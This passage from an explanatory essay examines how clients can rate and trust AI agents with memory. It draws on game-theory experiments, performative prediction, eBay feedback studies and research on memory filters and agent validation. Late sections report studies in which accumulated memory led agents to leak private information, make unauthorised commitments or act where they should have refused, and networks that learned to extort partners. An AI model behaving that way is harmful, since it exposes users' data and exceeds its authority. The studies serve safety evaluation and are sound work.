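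In the main test, Qwen3-8B, a small language model, played 50 rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt against a scripted partner. In the stag hunt, a player can hunt hare for a guaranteed 2 points or hunt stag for 5 points, which it gets only if its partner hunts stag too. The script had one probability of choosing the cooperative action and another of carrying it out successfully. Abdurahman and colleagues set these to 0 or 1, or to 0.15 or 0.85 for a noisy version, and ran each combination 25 times. The comparison agent saw the same history and also reasoned before acting, but wrote no profile.

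They scored the agents' judgments with F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. With profiles, the score for judging whether the partner was cooperative rose from 0.43 to 0.73 in the prisoner's dilemma and from 0.52 to 0.81 in the stag hunt. The score for judging competence rose from 0.69 to 0.89 in the prisoner's dilemma and hardly changed in the stag hunt, where it was already 0.85. Better judgments also led to better play. In the stag hunt, the shortfall from the best achievable payoff fell from 65 to 15 per cent.

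Abdurahman and colleagues tested whether a profile captures something lasting by having agents write it in one game and use it, unchanged, against the same partner in the other.

| F1 when judging the partner | No profile | Profile from the same game | Profile from the other game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, competence | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
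| Stag hunt, competence | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Stag hunt, cooperation | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

Profiles from the stag hunt worked very well in the prisoner's dilemma, but those from the prisoner's dilemma helped only a little with cooperation in the stag hunt, where the competence score was lower than with no profile.

These results show that a language model can summarise a partner's record in a form that is useful elsewhere, but not that it can identify a response rule, because the scripted partners didn't have one. Each cooperated with a fixed probability whatever the agent did, as in the older trust models. Had the partner played tit for tat, a kind agent would probably have rated it warm and a harsh agent cold, and their profiles would have conflicted like the two witnesses' reports. One of the eight traits, adaptability, covers adjustment to a partner's behaviour, but a rating of 6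 doesn't indicate whether the partner responds to a dispute with more care or with less.

Abdurahman and colleagues also ran four more realistic scenarios with language models as partners, which could respond. Profiles generally helped here too. In Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify hidden enemies, the villagers' win rate rose from 54 to 64 per cent when Qwen agents wrote their own profiles. This is better evidence that profiles are useful among responsive agents, but it doesn't show whether the profiles captured how partners respond to treatment or just how they behave on average.

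A summary of stable traits also goes out of date. When the scripted partner's traits switched after 25 rounds, agents with profiles were slow to notice, and some kept proposing to hunt stag for several rounds with a partner that had stopped cooperating. After the switch, agents with profiles judged competence in the stag hunt less accurately than agents without them (0.59 against 0.71).

### One record, several rules

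A rater trying to estimate the response rule itself has too little of the right evidence. For example, the patient client has cooperated with the agent in every round and received cooperation every time, so its record contains only the outcome CC. Of the 16 memory-one rules made up of zeros and ones, eight start with a 1. All eight fit this record perfectly, and more rounds of the same kind would not eliminate any of them.

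Adding the record of a hostile client who always defected helps, but one number is still unknown. The combined evidence gives (1, 0, ?, 0), and the second number rests on a single observation because the agent cooperated with that client only once. The missing number, $p_{DC}$, is 1 for tit for tat and 0 for grim trigger. A patient newcomer who takes over the hostile client's copy needs this number.

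Kim, Choi and Baek (2021), in *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, work out how many observations an onlooker needs in a similar case. The onlooker watches pairs of players who all follow the same rule but make the wrong move with a small probability $\epsilon$. If nearly everyone cooperates, the rule could be unconditional cooperation, (1, 1, 1, 0) or win-stay, lose-shift. Only mistakes lead to the outcomes that distinguish these rules, so the onlooker needs far more than $1/\epsilon$ observations. With one mistake in a hundred moves, that means many hundreds of rounds. The difference matters because the best reply to an unconditional cooperator is to defect every time, while the best reply to win-stay, lose-shift is to play the same way, provided that a player who cooperates gives up less than half of what the partner gains.

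Inconsistent partners provide much better evidence. With the witness who cooperated at random 30 per cent of the time, the tit-for-tat agent reaches all four outcomes, in 9, 21, 21 and 49 per cent of rounds. But CC is the 9 per cent outcome, so it occurs only about three times in thirty rounds. That might be enough for an agent that follows its rule exactly, but language models seldom do. If the true value of $p_{CC}$ were 0.8, an estimate from three observations would have a standard error of 0.23. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take 16 observations, or about 180 rounds at that rate.

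The agent's rule may change over the course of a long record. Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments*, had 188 people play 100 rounds, some with the same partner throughout and others with a new one each round. They concluded that experiments of fewer than 25 rounds mostly capture people learning the game. An agent that starts with an empty notebook may go through a similar phase, in which case its first month would be a poor guide to the rule it settles into.

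### Longer memories and richer models

An agent with months of notes may not follow any memory-one rule. Tit for two tats, for example, defects only after two defections in a row. A client that defects every other round never triggers a defection, so it will conclude that the agent always cooperates. A client that defects at random in 70 per cent of rounds will find that the agent cooperates only 30 per cent of the time after a defection. Each client has correctly estimated a memory-one rule from its own record, but the two rules differ. The estimates were supposed to be stable across clients, but they depend on how the client behaves, which is the same flaw the simple score had.

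Models with longer memory can represent such agents but are hard to estimate. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* that a rule based on the last two rounds needs 16 probabilities, compared with four for a rule based on one round. If every probability is either zero or one, there are 65,536 possible two-round rules and 16 one-round rules. A rule based on the last ten rounds needs more than a million probabilities.

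Simplifying assumptions reduce the number of probabilities to estimate. Glynatsi and colleagues study counting rules, in which a player considers only how many times its partner cooperated in the last $n$ rounds, so a rule covering ten rounds needs 11 probabilities. Montero-Porras and colleagues fitted hidden Markov models with up to four states, each with its own response probabilities, so that a player could move from one rule to another during the game. They fitted each model to a group of people with similar records, rather than to individuals, to have enough data. A rater could similarly pool data from many copies of the same agent, but only if their memories had not already made them respond differently.

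A theorem by William Press and Freeman Dyson partly justifies using short rules. According to *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019), a player facing a partner with a longer memory gets the same score as it would against some partner whose memory is as short as its own. A client that reacts only to the last round can therefore predict its own average score by treating the agent as if it did the same. But the equivalent short rule can differ from one client to another, as it does with tit for two tats, so one client's estimate may not hold for another.

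The agent always follows a stable rule in a trivial sense, because its policy $\pi$ stays the same until a developer changes the model. But an agent that keeps adding to its notes may never be in the same memory state twice, so nobody could estimate this rule from its behaviour. The second view is useful only if a short summary of the history, such as the last round or the number of recent disputes, predicts the agent's behaviour nearly as well as its whole memory would. Such a summary could easily fail if one remark in the notes, such as "client is difficult", affects the agent more than fifty uneventful orders do.

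### Probing

A rater can also create the outcomes that its record lacks. Suppose an agent and a client have always cooperated with each other, and the client wants to know whether the agent is playing tit for tat, grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift. More mutual cooperation won't help, because all three strategies would keep cooperating. The client can tell them apart in four rounds, starting with a defection in the first. All three strategies defect in the second round. If the client cooperates in that round, tit for tat returns to cooperation in the third, while the other two defect again. If the client then defects in the third round, win-stay, lose-shift cooperates in the fourth and grim trigger doesn't.

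But the test can hurt the client. If the agent plays grim trigger, the client will get at most 1 point per round from then on instead of 3, and will lose nearly 200 points over 100 further rounds. In the purchasing case, a test might mean disputing a correct invoice or withholding information that the agent needs. If the agent doesn't follow its rule exactly, the client would need to run many such tests.

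Unless the client uses a saved copy, any test of how the agent responds also enters the agent's memory. If a patient client disputes one good order to see how the agent reacts, the agent may ask it to confirm every step in writing a month later.

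## Counting the rating as an influence on the agent

A test order is only one of the client actions that can end up in an agent's notes. Giving the purchasing agent a large order without supervision, refusing it one, and publishing a score can all change how it behaves later. On the third view, a rater should consider these effects when deciding how to treat an agent and what to report about it, because a rating is both a forecast of the agent's behaviour and a choice that affects it.

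A rating can affect the agent in several ways. The rater may act on its own rating by trusting the agent with more or less. Other clients may read the rating and change how they treat the agent. The agent may also find the rating in its own notes.

### Learning and discipline

When online markets were new, economists were already studying how ratings affect the people being rated. Dellarocas (2003), in *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments*, writes that word of mouth has historically promoted "discipline and learning". People learn from it who is honest or able, and fear of exclusion disciplines those who might cheat. Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, follow Dellarocas in separating a signalling role from a sanctioning role. Signalling suits a product whose quality is the same for every buyer, since buyers' reports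 can be combined to estimate that quality, while sanctioning suits a provider that can decide how well to serve each buyer. Jurca and Faltings (2011), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, explain that a provider no longer gains by cheating if reports of past transactions are truthful, because future clients act on those reports.

A single rating is nearly useless for learning about a seller, since it moves a beta score only from 1/2 to 2/3 or 1/3, but it can be enough to discipline the seller. Suppose careful work costs a seller an extra $1 and lowers the chance of a bad result from 60 to 10 per cent. The seller will take care if a bad rating would cost it at least $2 in later sales, because care lowers the chance of a bad rating by 50 percentage points. Dellarocas analysed a market of this kind in which buyers see only the number of negative ratings among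 a seller's latest $N$, and found that the highest efficiency the market can reach doesn't depend on $N$. Publishing only the latest rating therefore works as well as publishing hundreds. Roughly, this is because a longer window makes each rating matter less but also counts it for longer.

A long public record can even weaken discipline. *The Digitization of Word of Mouth* (Dellarocas, 2003), a survey of the field, explains that a seller with an established reputation can cheat now and then with little damage to that reputation, because one bad rating barely changes what buyers believe. It suggests publishing only recent feedback. This argument for forgetting differs from the one behind the forgetting factor, because dropping old ratings gives the seller a reason to keep working hard even if those ratings are still accurate.

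Jurca and Faltings say that consistent quality is a common assumption for "web services or intelligent agents", whose failures come from random events rather than an operator's plan. Under that assumption, signalling would be the right role for an agent's rating, but the assumption fails for an agent whose memory leads it to treat clients differently. Sanctioning may not work either, because the agent may never consider its future earnings.

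### Predictions that change what they predict

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if making it changes what it predicts, and Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of predictions that make themselves more likely to come true and others that make themselves less likely to. A bank may charge more interest to customers it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. A navigation system may send so many drivers down the fastest route that it stops being the fastest. Some American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then help them, so the prediction is wrong when the help works.

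To put this formally, let $\theta$ be a predictive model and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the data that result once people use it. $\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D})$ is the model's average error on data $\mathcal{D}$. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that result from using it:

$$\theta_{S} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_{S}))$$

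Retraining a stable model on new data leaves it as it was. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model faces the data that result from its own use:

$$\theta_{O} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta))$$

Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that there can be several stable models, and that a stable model need not be optimal, nor an optimal one stable. Optimality is also harder to check, because the developer has to know what would have happened under every alternative, whereas checking stability requires only the data that the model gives rise to.

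### Two beliefs that confirm themselves

Suppose the purchasing agent handles 90 per cent of orders well if the client trusts it and 20 per cent if the client doesn't. Trusting it might mean giving it access to the client's records and letting it place orders without approval at every step. The client trusts the agent whenever the client expects it to handle at least 50 per cent of orders well.

A client that starts out expecting good work 60 per cent of the time will trust the agent, get good work 90 per cent of the time and raise its estimate. One that starts at 40 per cent will withhold trust, get good work 20 per cent of the time and lower its estimate. Both opening beliefs are self-confirming, and both clients end up with accurate forecasts, since 0.9 and 0.2 are both stable in the sense above. Neither client will see any sign of a mistake in its record, and more orders will only make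 each more certain.

Even clients with the same opening belief can end up on different sides. Suppose each client uses the beta score, which starts at 1/2, so that it trusts the agent as long as successes are at least as numerous as failures. Let $u$ be the probability that the client ends up trusting the agent for good when the two counts are equal, and $v$ the same probability when failures lead by one. When successes lead by one, they lose that lead at some point with probability $0.1/0.9 = 1/9$. When failures lead by two, their lead shrinks back to one at some point with probability $0.2/0.8 = 1/4$. Therefore

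$$u = 0.9\left(\tfrac{8}{9} + \tfrac{1}{9}u\right) + 0.1\,v, \qquad v = 0.2\,u + 0.8\cdot\tfrac14 v$$

The solution is $u = 32/35$ and $v = 8/35$. About 91 per cent of clients end up trusting the agent permanently, and the other 9 per cent permanently distrust it. The probability of lasting trust is 99 per cent if the first order goes well and 23 per cent if it goes badly. A few unlucky clients will therefore publish scores near 0.2 for an agent identical to the one other clients score at 0.9.

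Even a client that knew the agent does good work 90 per cent of the time when trusted and 20 per cent when distrusted would still have to choose whether to trust it, and accuracy is a poor basis for that choice. If the client always forecasts the true rate, its average squared error is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ when it trusts the agent and $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ when it doesn't, so its forecasts are more accurate when it trusts the agent. But if the distrusted agent did good work only 5 per cent of the time, the error under distrust would fall to $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$. A rater that cared only about accuracy would then distrust the agent, because work that is almost always bad is easier to predict than work that is usually good. The school districts are right to accept failed predictions, because they want students to graduate.

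### When past treatment still counts

In this example, the agent responds at once to how the client treats it now. An agent with memory also carries the effects of earlier treatment. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, study this case by letting the response depend on the previous state $d$ as well as on the current model $\theta$. In one version, the state moves a fraction $\delta$ of the way towards the response that $\theta$ would eventually produce:

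$$d' = (1-\delta)\,d + \delta\,\mathcal{D}(\theta)$$

Suppose the purchasing agent works this way with $\delta = 0.1$, and that after months of distrust its success rate has settled at 20 per cent. If a client now trusts it with one order, the rate rises to 27 per cent, but that order will probably still go wrong and make distrust look justified. After five such orders, the rate is still only 49 per cent, and the client can expect about two successes and three failures. A client that gives up then will conclude that it gave the agent a fair chance, although a sixth order would have raised the rate above 50 per cent.

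Revising a forecast after every result can also fail. Brown and colleagues give the example $d' = 1 + \varepsilon d + \varepsilon\theta$, where the forecaster always predicts the last outcome, so each forecast is 1 plus $2\varepsilon$ times the one before. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, forecasts that start at 1 go to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37 and keep growing. If the response depended only on the current forecast, they would converge to 2.5. A success rate can't grow without limit, but a rater could similarly keep revising its forecasts in response to changes that those forecasts cause. Brown and colleagues also analyse a slower method, in which the forecaster retrains its model only once the response has nearly settled. For a client, this would mean treating the agent the same way for long enough to see the full effect before judging it.

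How long is enough depends on how quickly the effects of old treatment fade, and for an agent with notes they may not fade steadily. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops the assumption of steady fading and lets the data depend in any way on the whole history of models. Its example is a music platform, where someone's listening depends on years of recommendations. An analysis of an agent with notes may need to allow for the same kind of dependence, since a remark from the agent's first week can stay in the notes unchanged until something overwrites it.

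### Trust and suspicion among people

Experiments on people provide evidence that trust can be self-fulfilling. In *The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust*, Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo (2007) call a person trust responsive if she fulfils trust because she believes that the other person trusts her. They asked trusters how confident they were that the trustee would fulfil their trust, then gave trustees evidence about this confidence and asked them to estimate it. This let them separate trust responsiveness from other reasons to be trustworthy, such as a dislike of inequality. They found strong trust responsiveness, especially when trustees saw the truster as kind or in need, but kindness and need had this effect only in combination with trust responsiveness.

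Sapienza and Zingales (2009), in *Is Mistrust Self-Fulfilling?*, found that people act in an untrustworthy way when they see that others expect little of them. They suggest that people repay trust partly to avoid guilt.

Suspicion can also cause the behaviour suspected, even in people who have done nothing wrong. Dellarocas describes Douglas Diamond's model of lending, in which some borrowers always choose safe projects, some always choose risky ones, and others choose whatever pays best in the long run. If lenders suspect that many borrowers are risky, they charge high interest, which makes risky projects the better choice for the third group. Some of that group then default. Those lucky enough not to default build a good record, pay lower interest and switch to safe projects to protect that record.

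The studies show that the worked example is realistic for some agents, and that the same pattern can have quite different causes. A remedy that appeals to guilt or self-interest might do nothing for an agent whose notes simply contain too many disputes. They don't show how a language model will respond. A model may not feel guilt or plan for lower interest rates, although it could still imitate human reactions it learned from text.

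### Retaliation on eBay

Rated parties can also influence their raters, as they did on the auction site eBay. Until 2007, buyers and sellers there could rate each other, and each rating became public immediately. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) examined about 700,000 transactions from seven countries. About 70 per cent of buyers and sellers left feedback. If they had decided independently, both sides would have left feedback in about 49 per cent of transactions, but both did in 64 per cent. Sellers left feedback 87 per cent of the time when the buyer had already done so, and 51 per cent when the buyer had not.

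The two ratings were also correlated, at 0.35 when the buyer rated second and 0.88 when the seller did. A bad transaction can leave both sides unhappy, which would explain some correlation but not why it depended so much on who went first. When both sides left problematic feedback (negative, neutral or later withdrawn), the seller had gone second in more than 85 per cent of cases. Sellers who left negative feedback typically did so within a day if the buyer's rating was negative, but took about three days if it was positive.

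Buyers had good reason to keep quiet about bad sellers. When only the buyer left problematic feedback, the buyer had usually waited for the seller to rate first. Dellarocas cites a separate dataset in which 99.1 per cent of buyers' comments were positive, but points out that we can't tell from this figure alone whether sellers behaved well or buyers were afraid to complain. Bolton and colleagues' findings suggest that fear was at least part of the explanation.

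One remedy was to hide each rating until neither side could respond to the other's. Another, which eBay adopted, was to let buyers give additional ratings that sellers couldn't answer. Reciprocity also encouraged people to report satisfactory trades, so removing it altogether could have left eBay with too many bad reports instead of too few.

A client of the purchasing agent could face the same problem if the agent can see its ratings. A client that expects a low score to make the agent guarded, or expects the agent to score it in return, may give a 7 when it means a 4. Keeping scores out of the agent's memory would be an easy precaution, but other clients could still read the 4 and treat the agent with suspicion, and that treatment could end up in the agent's notes.

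### Extortion that turns into cooperation

On eBay, the possibility of retaliation made ratings less informative, but in an experiment on artificial agents, mutual pressure led to cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players got 1 point if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1.

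Each network was a sequence model, which chose each move based on the whole game so far. It played half of its games against another learning network and half against a simple player with a random memory-one rule and a random probability of cooperating at the start. It wasn't told which kind of partner it had, so it had to work this out from the partner's moves. Networks trained in this mixed pool ended up cooperating with each other.

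To find out why, Weis and colleagues first trained a network only against the simple players. It learned to identify its partner's rule during the game and switch to the highest-scoring reply. Its weights didn't change during play, so it was adapting only to the record it was given, much as a language-model agent adapts to its notes. Researchers call this in-context learning.

They next froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned extortion, which means making it profitable for a partner to cooperate while taking more than a fair share. Press and Dyson showed in 2012 that a memory-one rule can do this. With the 5, 3, 1 and 0 points used earlier, one such rule is

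$$\mathbf{p} = \left(\tfrac{11}{13},\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac{7}{26},\ 0\right)$$

A partner that always defects against this rule gets 1 point per round in the long run. A partner that always cooperates gets 1.91, so it does better by cooperating, but the extorter gets 3.73 because it still defects in 36 per cent of rounds. The frozen network was vulnerable because it adapted so well. It looked for the best reply to whatever its partner did, so the partner could decide what that reply would be.

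Finally, Weis and colleagues trained two extorting networks against each other. Two players using the fixed rule above would eventually get stuck defecting, because neither cooperates after a round in which both defected. But these networks adapted to each other. During a game, each one's attempt at extortion pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training then reinforced that cooperation in their weights.

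They also changed the training in two ways to see what the cooperation depended on. In one version, they removed the simple players, so the networks had no varied partners to learn from. In the other, they told each network at the start which rule a simple player would follow, or that its partner was another learner. The networks ended up defecting in both versions. Knowing the partner in advance probably made it unnecessary to adapt during the game, and a partner can't shape the behaviour of a network that doesn't adapt.

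The result doesn't hold for every training method. In the mixed pool, networks learned to cooperate whether Weis and colleagues trained them with a standard reinforcement-learning method or a new one of their own. But when the researchers trained two extorters against each other with the standard method, the networks moved towards cooperation at first, and some later collapsed into defection.

These are small networks trained on one game, not deployed language models. Each had a memory of 128 numbers, and the new method used 200,000 games for initial training and then up to 30 rounds of 20,000 more. Weis and colleagues expect the mechanism to extend to large models, which also learn in context and train on varied data, but they did not test this. The networks became cooperative through weight updates over many games, whereas a deployed purchasing agent usually keeps the same weights and changes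 only its notes. The purchasing agent may therefore be easy to exploit, like the frozen network, without going through the training that made exploitation mutual.

### Exploiting an agent and praising it

A rater that can shape an agent can also exploit it. Suppose a rater uses the extortion rule above and the agent learns to cooperate in every round. The rater cooperates in only 64 per cent of rounds, but it truthfully reports that the agent cooperated in 100 per cent. A fair partner that always cooperated could report the same figure, yet the agent earns 3 points per round with the fair partner and only 1.91 with the extorter. The extorter's report therefore makes forced concessions look like good character.

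Adding the rater's own moves to the report would reveal the unequal treatment, but it might also make the agent look even better. Readers would see the agent cooperating after its partner defected, and could easily conclude that it is forgiving.

In the purchasing case, a client could react angrily whenever the agent asks for approval or checks a supplier's credentials, until the agent's notes include an instruction to stop. The client could then honestly rate it 10 out of 10 for speed. The loss would often fall on someone else, such as a third client that takes over this copy or the supplier whose invoice nobody checked.

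A platform that publishes ratings can also have its own interests. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) models a platform that can earn more by making its reputation system less accurate, even if it has to pay to do so. The platform profits from ratings that serve its users badly, until they become so inaccurate that good sellers leave and buyers eventually stop trusting the market. If publishers may choose ratings for their effects, they can more easily present self-serving ratings as an attempt to improve the agents.

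A client might give a poor agent an 8 to encourage it, or because it expects other clients to trust an 8 and get better work. Even if these clients mean well, when many of them do this, a newcomer can no longer tell what an 8 means. Clients can avoid part of the problem by separating how they treat the agent from how they report on it. A client can trust the agent more than its record justifies, because that may improve it, and still report accurately what happened and how it treated the agent. But an accurate low score can still make other clients suspicious, so the rater can't completely avoid influencing the agent.

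Defenders of shaping can reply that it often benefits both sides. Learning-aware agents take into account that their partners are learning. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) note in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that adding one such agent to a group of ordinary learners often leads to better outcomes for everyone, because the group avoids settling into mutual defection. Under the extortion rule above, for example, the exploited partner gets 1.91 points per round, less than the 3 it would get from fair cooperation but more than the 1 it would get if both always defected.

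In the experiments by Weis and colleagues, shaping led to full cooperation only when the networks shaped each other. Each network could make the other worse off by defecting, and each kept adapting to the other over long games. They had learned to adapt by playing varied partners and didn't know in advance whom they faced. But partway through training, they mostly defected against simple players whose rules didn't resemble tit for tat, so a partner that never responded to defection would probably be treated badly.

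Most clients and agents don't meet these conditions. A client can threaten to switch supplier or give a low score, while the purchasing agent usually has no comparable way to penalize bad treatment. Developers could give it one, such as the ability to rate clients or refuse work from abusive ones. But when eBay sellers had that kind of power over buyers, they used it to discourage complaints.

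## Testing the agent's present state

How the purchasing agent handles the next order depends on its model, its memory state and the order itself, whatever earlier clients did to it. On the fourth view, a rater should therefore examine the agent's present state instead of inferring it from the agent's past. This is possible with an agent, unlike a person, because an agent is software. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) points out that one can run several copies of an AI, erase its memory or inspect its code.

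A client could load a snapshot of the agent's memory into a copy, dispute an order with the copy and then delete it. The working agent would have no trace of the dispute. Copying also makes risky tests practical. The four-round test for grim trigger uses only computing time when run on a copy, and the client can repeat it fifty times from the same starting point. A tester could even distinguish a Pólya urn from a coin by emptying a copy's memory, which is impossible from a passive record alone.

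### Evidence that expires

A test result is useful only while the agent stays much the same. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, proposes a trust layer for agents that hire one another, in which test results expire. The title refers to George Akerlof's 1970 argument that buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones will pay only an average price. That price is too low for good sellers, so they leave and average quality falls further. Mittal thinks the same can happen with agents, because the common protocols for connecting them let an agent list its skills but not how reliably it performs them.

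In Mittal's scheme, an agent might advertise that it summarises a certain type of contract clause correctly about 91 per cent of the time. The advertisement would also include the benchmark, the version of the underlying model, a validity period of thirty days and a warning that accuracy falls for texts above roughly 8,000 tokens. A client could check the claim by setting a task whose answer it already knows (a challenge), or rely on a signed test result from a third party (an attestation). Honest advertising is profitable if a poor agent's costs of keeping up a false claim through these checks exceed its gains from the claim. In Mittal's simulation, overclaiming collapses at exactly that point, but Mittal chose the agents' success rates, so the simulation illustrates the theory and is not evidence about real markets.

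Test results in this scheme expire after a set time, or immediately if the provider changes the underlying model. A forgetting factor, by contrast, responds to such a change only after clients have had bad outcomes.

However, the purchasing agent's two copies run on the same model version, so a certificate the agent earned before meeting either client would stay valid for both copies until the thirty days ran out, even if one had become slow and guarded in the first week. Other proposals also leave out memory. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a check, just before an agent runs, that its model, its tools and a digital fingerprint of its standing instructions match approved versions. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) proposes recording what each piece of evidence depends on, such as a model, a tool or a dataset, so that a change cancels only the evidence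 it affects. Memory could easily be added to that list.

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) names memory as a cause of drift after deployment and calls on developers to refresh their evidence. It reviews 262 papers on validating agents and finds 105 on behaviour but only 14 on validity over time.

If a developer added a fingerprint of the memory to the certificate, the fingerprint would change whenever the agent saved a note. Requiring the fingerprint to match would then cancel the certificate after almost every order. The developer therefore has to limit how the memory changes or retest the agent as the memory changes.

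### Resets and filters

The simplest way to keep a test result valid is to restore the tested snapshot after every job. Each new client then gets exactly the agent that passed, unchanged by earlier clients, but the agent loses anything it learned from those jobs.

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, measured how much worse agents perform without memory, using tasks in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. Some tasks required a fact from an earlier session, such as a refund that the agent had agreed to. They checked that this fact was available nowhere else, and agents without memory failed all of these tasks. With memory, agents succeeded on 55 to 100 per cent of the easiest ones. On tasks that didn't depend on earlier sessions, agents without memory succeeded 83 to 100 per cent of the time. The effect of a reset therefore depends mainly on how much of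 the work builds on earlier work. If a fifth of purchasing orders depend on earlier sessions, and memory would let the agent get 80 per cent of those right, resetting it lowers its overall success rate by 16 percentage points. Restoring an old snapshot can also cause errors, such as sending an order to a supplier's former address.

Developers can control what enters memory instead of discarding everything. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a framework called SSGM that puts a layer of software between the agent and its memory. Before the agent saves a note, the layer checks it against a set of protected facts and rejects it if they conflict. When the agent retrieves notes, the layer filters out any that are out of date or that the current user has no right to see. It also keeps an unalterable log of raw events, which developers can use to correct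 the notes or roll them back.

Lam and colleagues argue that regular correction limits drift. If each update adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, the error after $T$ updates can reach $T\epsilon$, but correcting the notes against the log every $N$ updates keeps it to about $N\epsilon$. With 1,000 updates and a correction every 50, the bound is twenty times lower. The bound assumes that each correction removes nearly all the accumulated error, and they ran no experiments to test it. They also note that the checks take time and that a strict filter may reject a legitimate update, such as a customer's new address, because it contradicts what is already in memory.

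Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, measure the second drawback. Their filter asks a language model five times how well the source supports a proposed note, and admits the note if the average score is at least 0.7 out of 1. In one test, they planted errors in real conversations so that half of the candidate facts were false. Of 50 true and 50 false statements, the filter admitted 29 true ones and 15 false ones. This reduced false entries from 50 to 34 per cent of the memory, but the filter also rejected 42 per cent of the true statements. On a second set of conversations, it kept 93 per cent of the true facts and reduced the share of false entries by nearly as much.

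But checking whether records are true would do little for the purchasing agent. "This client disputed every order" is true, so it would pass, and it could still make the agent guarded with everyone. Accurate records of harmless work can cause problems too. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* that experience from harmless tasks alone could make agents less safe in high-risk situations. They attribute this to the records' focus on carrying out tasks, which strengthened the agents' tendency to act when they should have refused.

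A developer can also leave the stored memory unchanged and filter what the model receives for each request. Liu and Ding (2026), in *What to Admit and How to Present*, tested two such filters on a benchmark of memory-related mistakes. Failures fell by 6.7 and 8.8 percentage points overall, but the agents failed to use a relevant preference 7.6 and 5.3 points more often. When a stored claim contradicted the evidence in front of the agent, the claim misled it in 92 per cent of cases without a filter, in at least 82 per cent with one, and in none when the agent had no memory.

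Safety and usefulness don't always conflict. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a filter that uses signals from a checking program to keep poor-quality experience out of memory. Agents with this filter had the best success rate in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But much depends on the method and the task, as Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *TAME*. They compared an agent that only stored lessons from past tasks, a second version that added an external safety guard, and a third that used their own method, TAME. This method attaches a warning about possible risks to each memory and adjusts that memory's priority according to how much it helped. Trustworthiness here is the share of separate test cases, on matters such as safety and privacy, in which the agent behaved acceptably.

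| Qwen3-32B after learning from tasks | Science accuracy | Science trustworthiness | Code accuracy | Code trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored lessons only | 0.875 | 0.796 | 0.833 | 0.395 |
| With external guard | 0.750 | 0.777 | 0.813 | 0.769 |
| TAME | 0.902 | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.522 |

The guard nearly doubled trustworthiness in code with a small loss of accuracy, but in science it lowered accuracy by 12.5 points without improving trustworthiness. TAME did best in science but was much less protective than the guard in code. TAME can also make an agent less useful. On tool-use tasks with another model, GPT-5.2, it scored 0.440, compared with 0.486 for an agent without memory.

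### The same test at different ages

If an agent's memory has to keep growing, a tester can examine the agent at several points along the way. A growing count of mistakes is not enough to establish that memory is making the agent worse. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Remembering More, Risking More*, using the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from January 2000 to August 2001, in order, and counted the unsafe replies, such as those that leaked private information or made commitments without authority. The total kept rising, but it also rose for an agent with no memory, which earlier messages could not have affected. As Enron approached collapse, there were more emails and they dealt with more sensitive matters.

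A running total can only go up, so a rise doesn't show that an agent has become worse. A success rate would mislead in the same way if it fell because the work got harder. Memory still did some damage, since agents with memory had more violations than the one without. But that gap doesn't show whether longer memory is more dangerous, because later emails may have given any memory more chances to do harm.

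Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore kept the test the same and varied only the memory. They reset the agent, replayed the first $\ell$ interactions to build up its memory, and gave it a fixed set of 40 test inputs. Memory was read-only during the test, so no test input could influence a later one. They did this at every 200 interactions. For each test input, they also generated a reply with the same model and settings but no memory. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without memory was safe, and they could match the unsafe content to something the agent had retrieved. For a memory design $a$, the result is

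$$q_a(\ell) = \frac{\text{test inputs with a memory-induced violation}}{\text{all test inputs}}$$

They applied this to the Enron emails and to two invented offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, with about 4,000 interactions each. They compared eight memory designs, and for most of them the rate rose as $\ell$ increased. In the two invented offices, it reached about 0.3 to 0.5 for designs that search the whole history for similar content. It stayed flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2, for a design that keeps only the latest items. Rates on the Enron emails were lower, at roughly 0.05 to 0.15, but the designs ranked in the same order.

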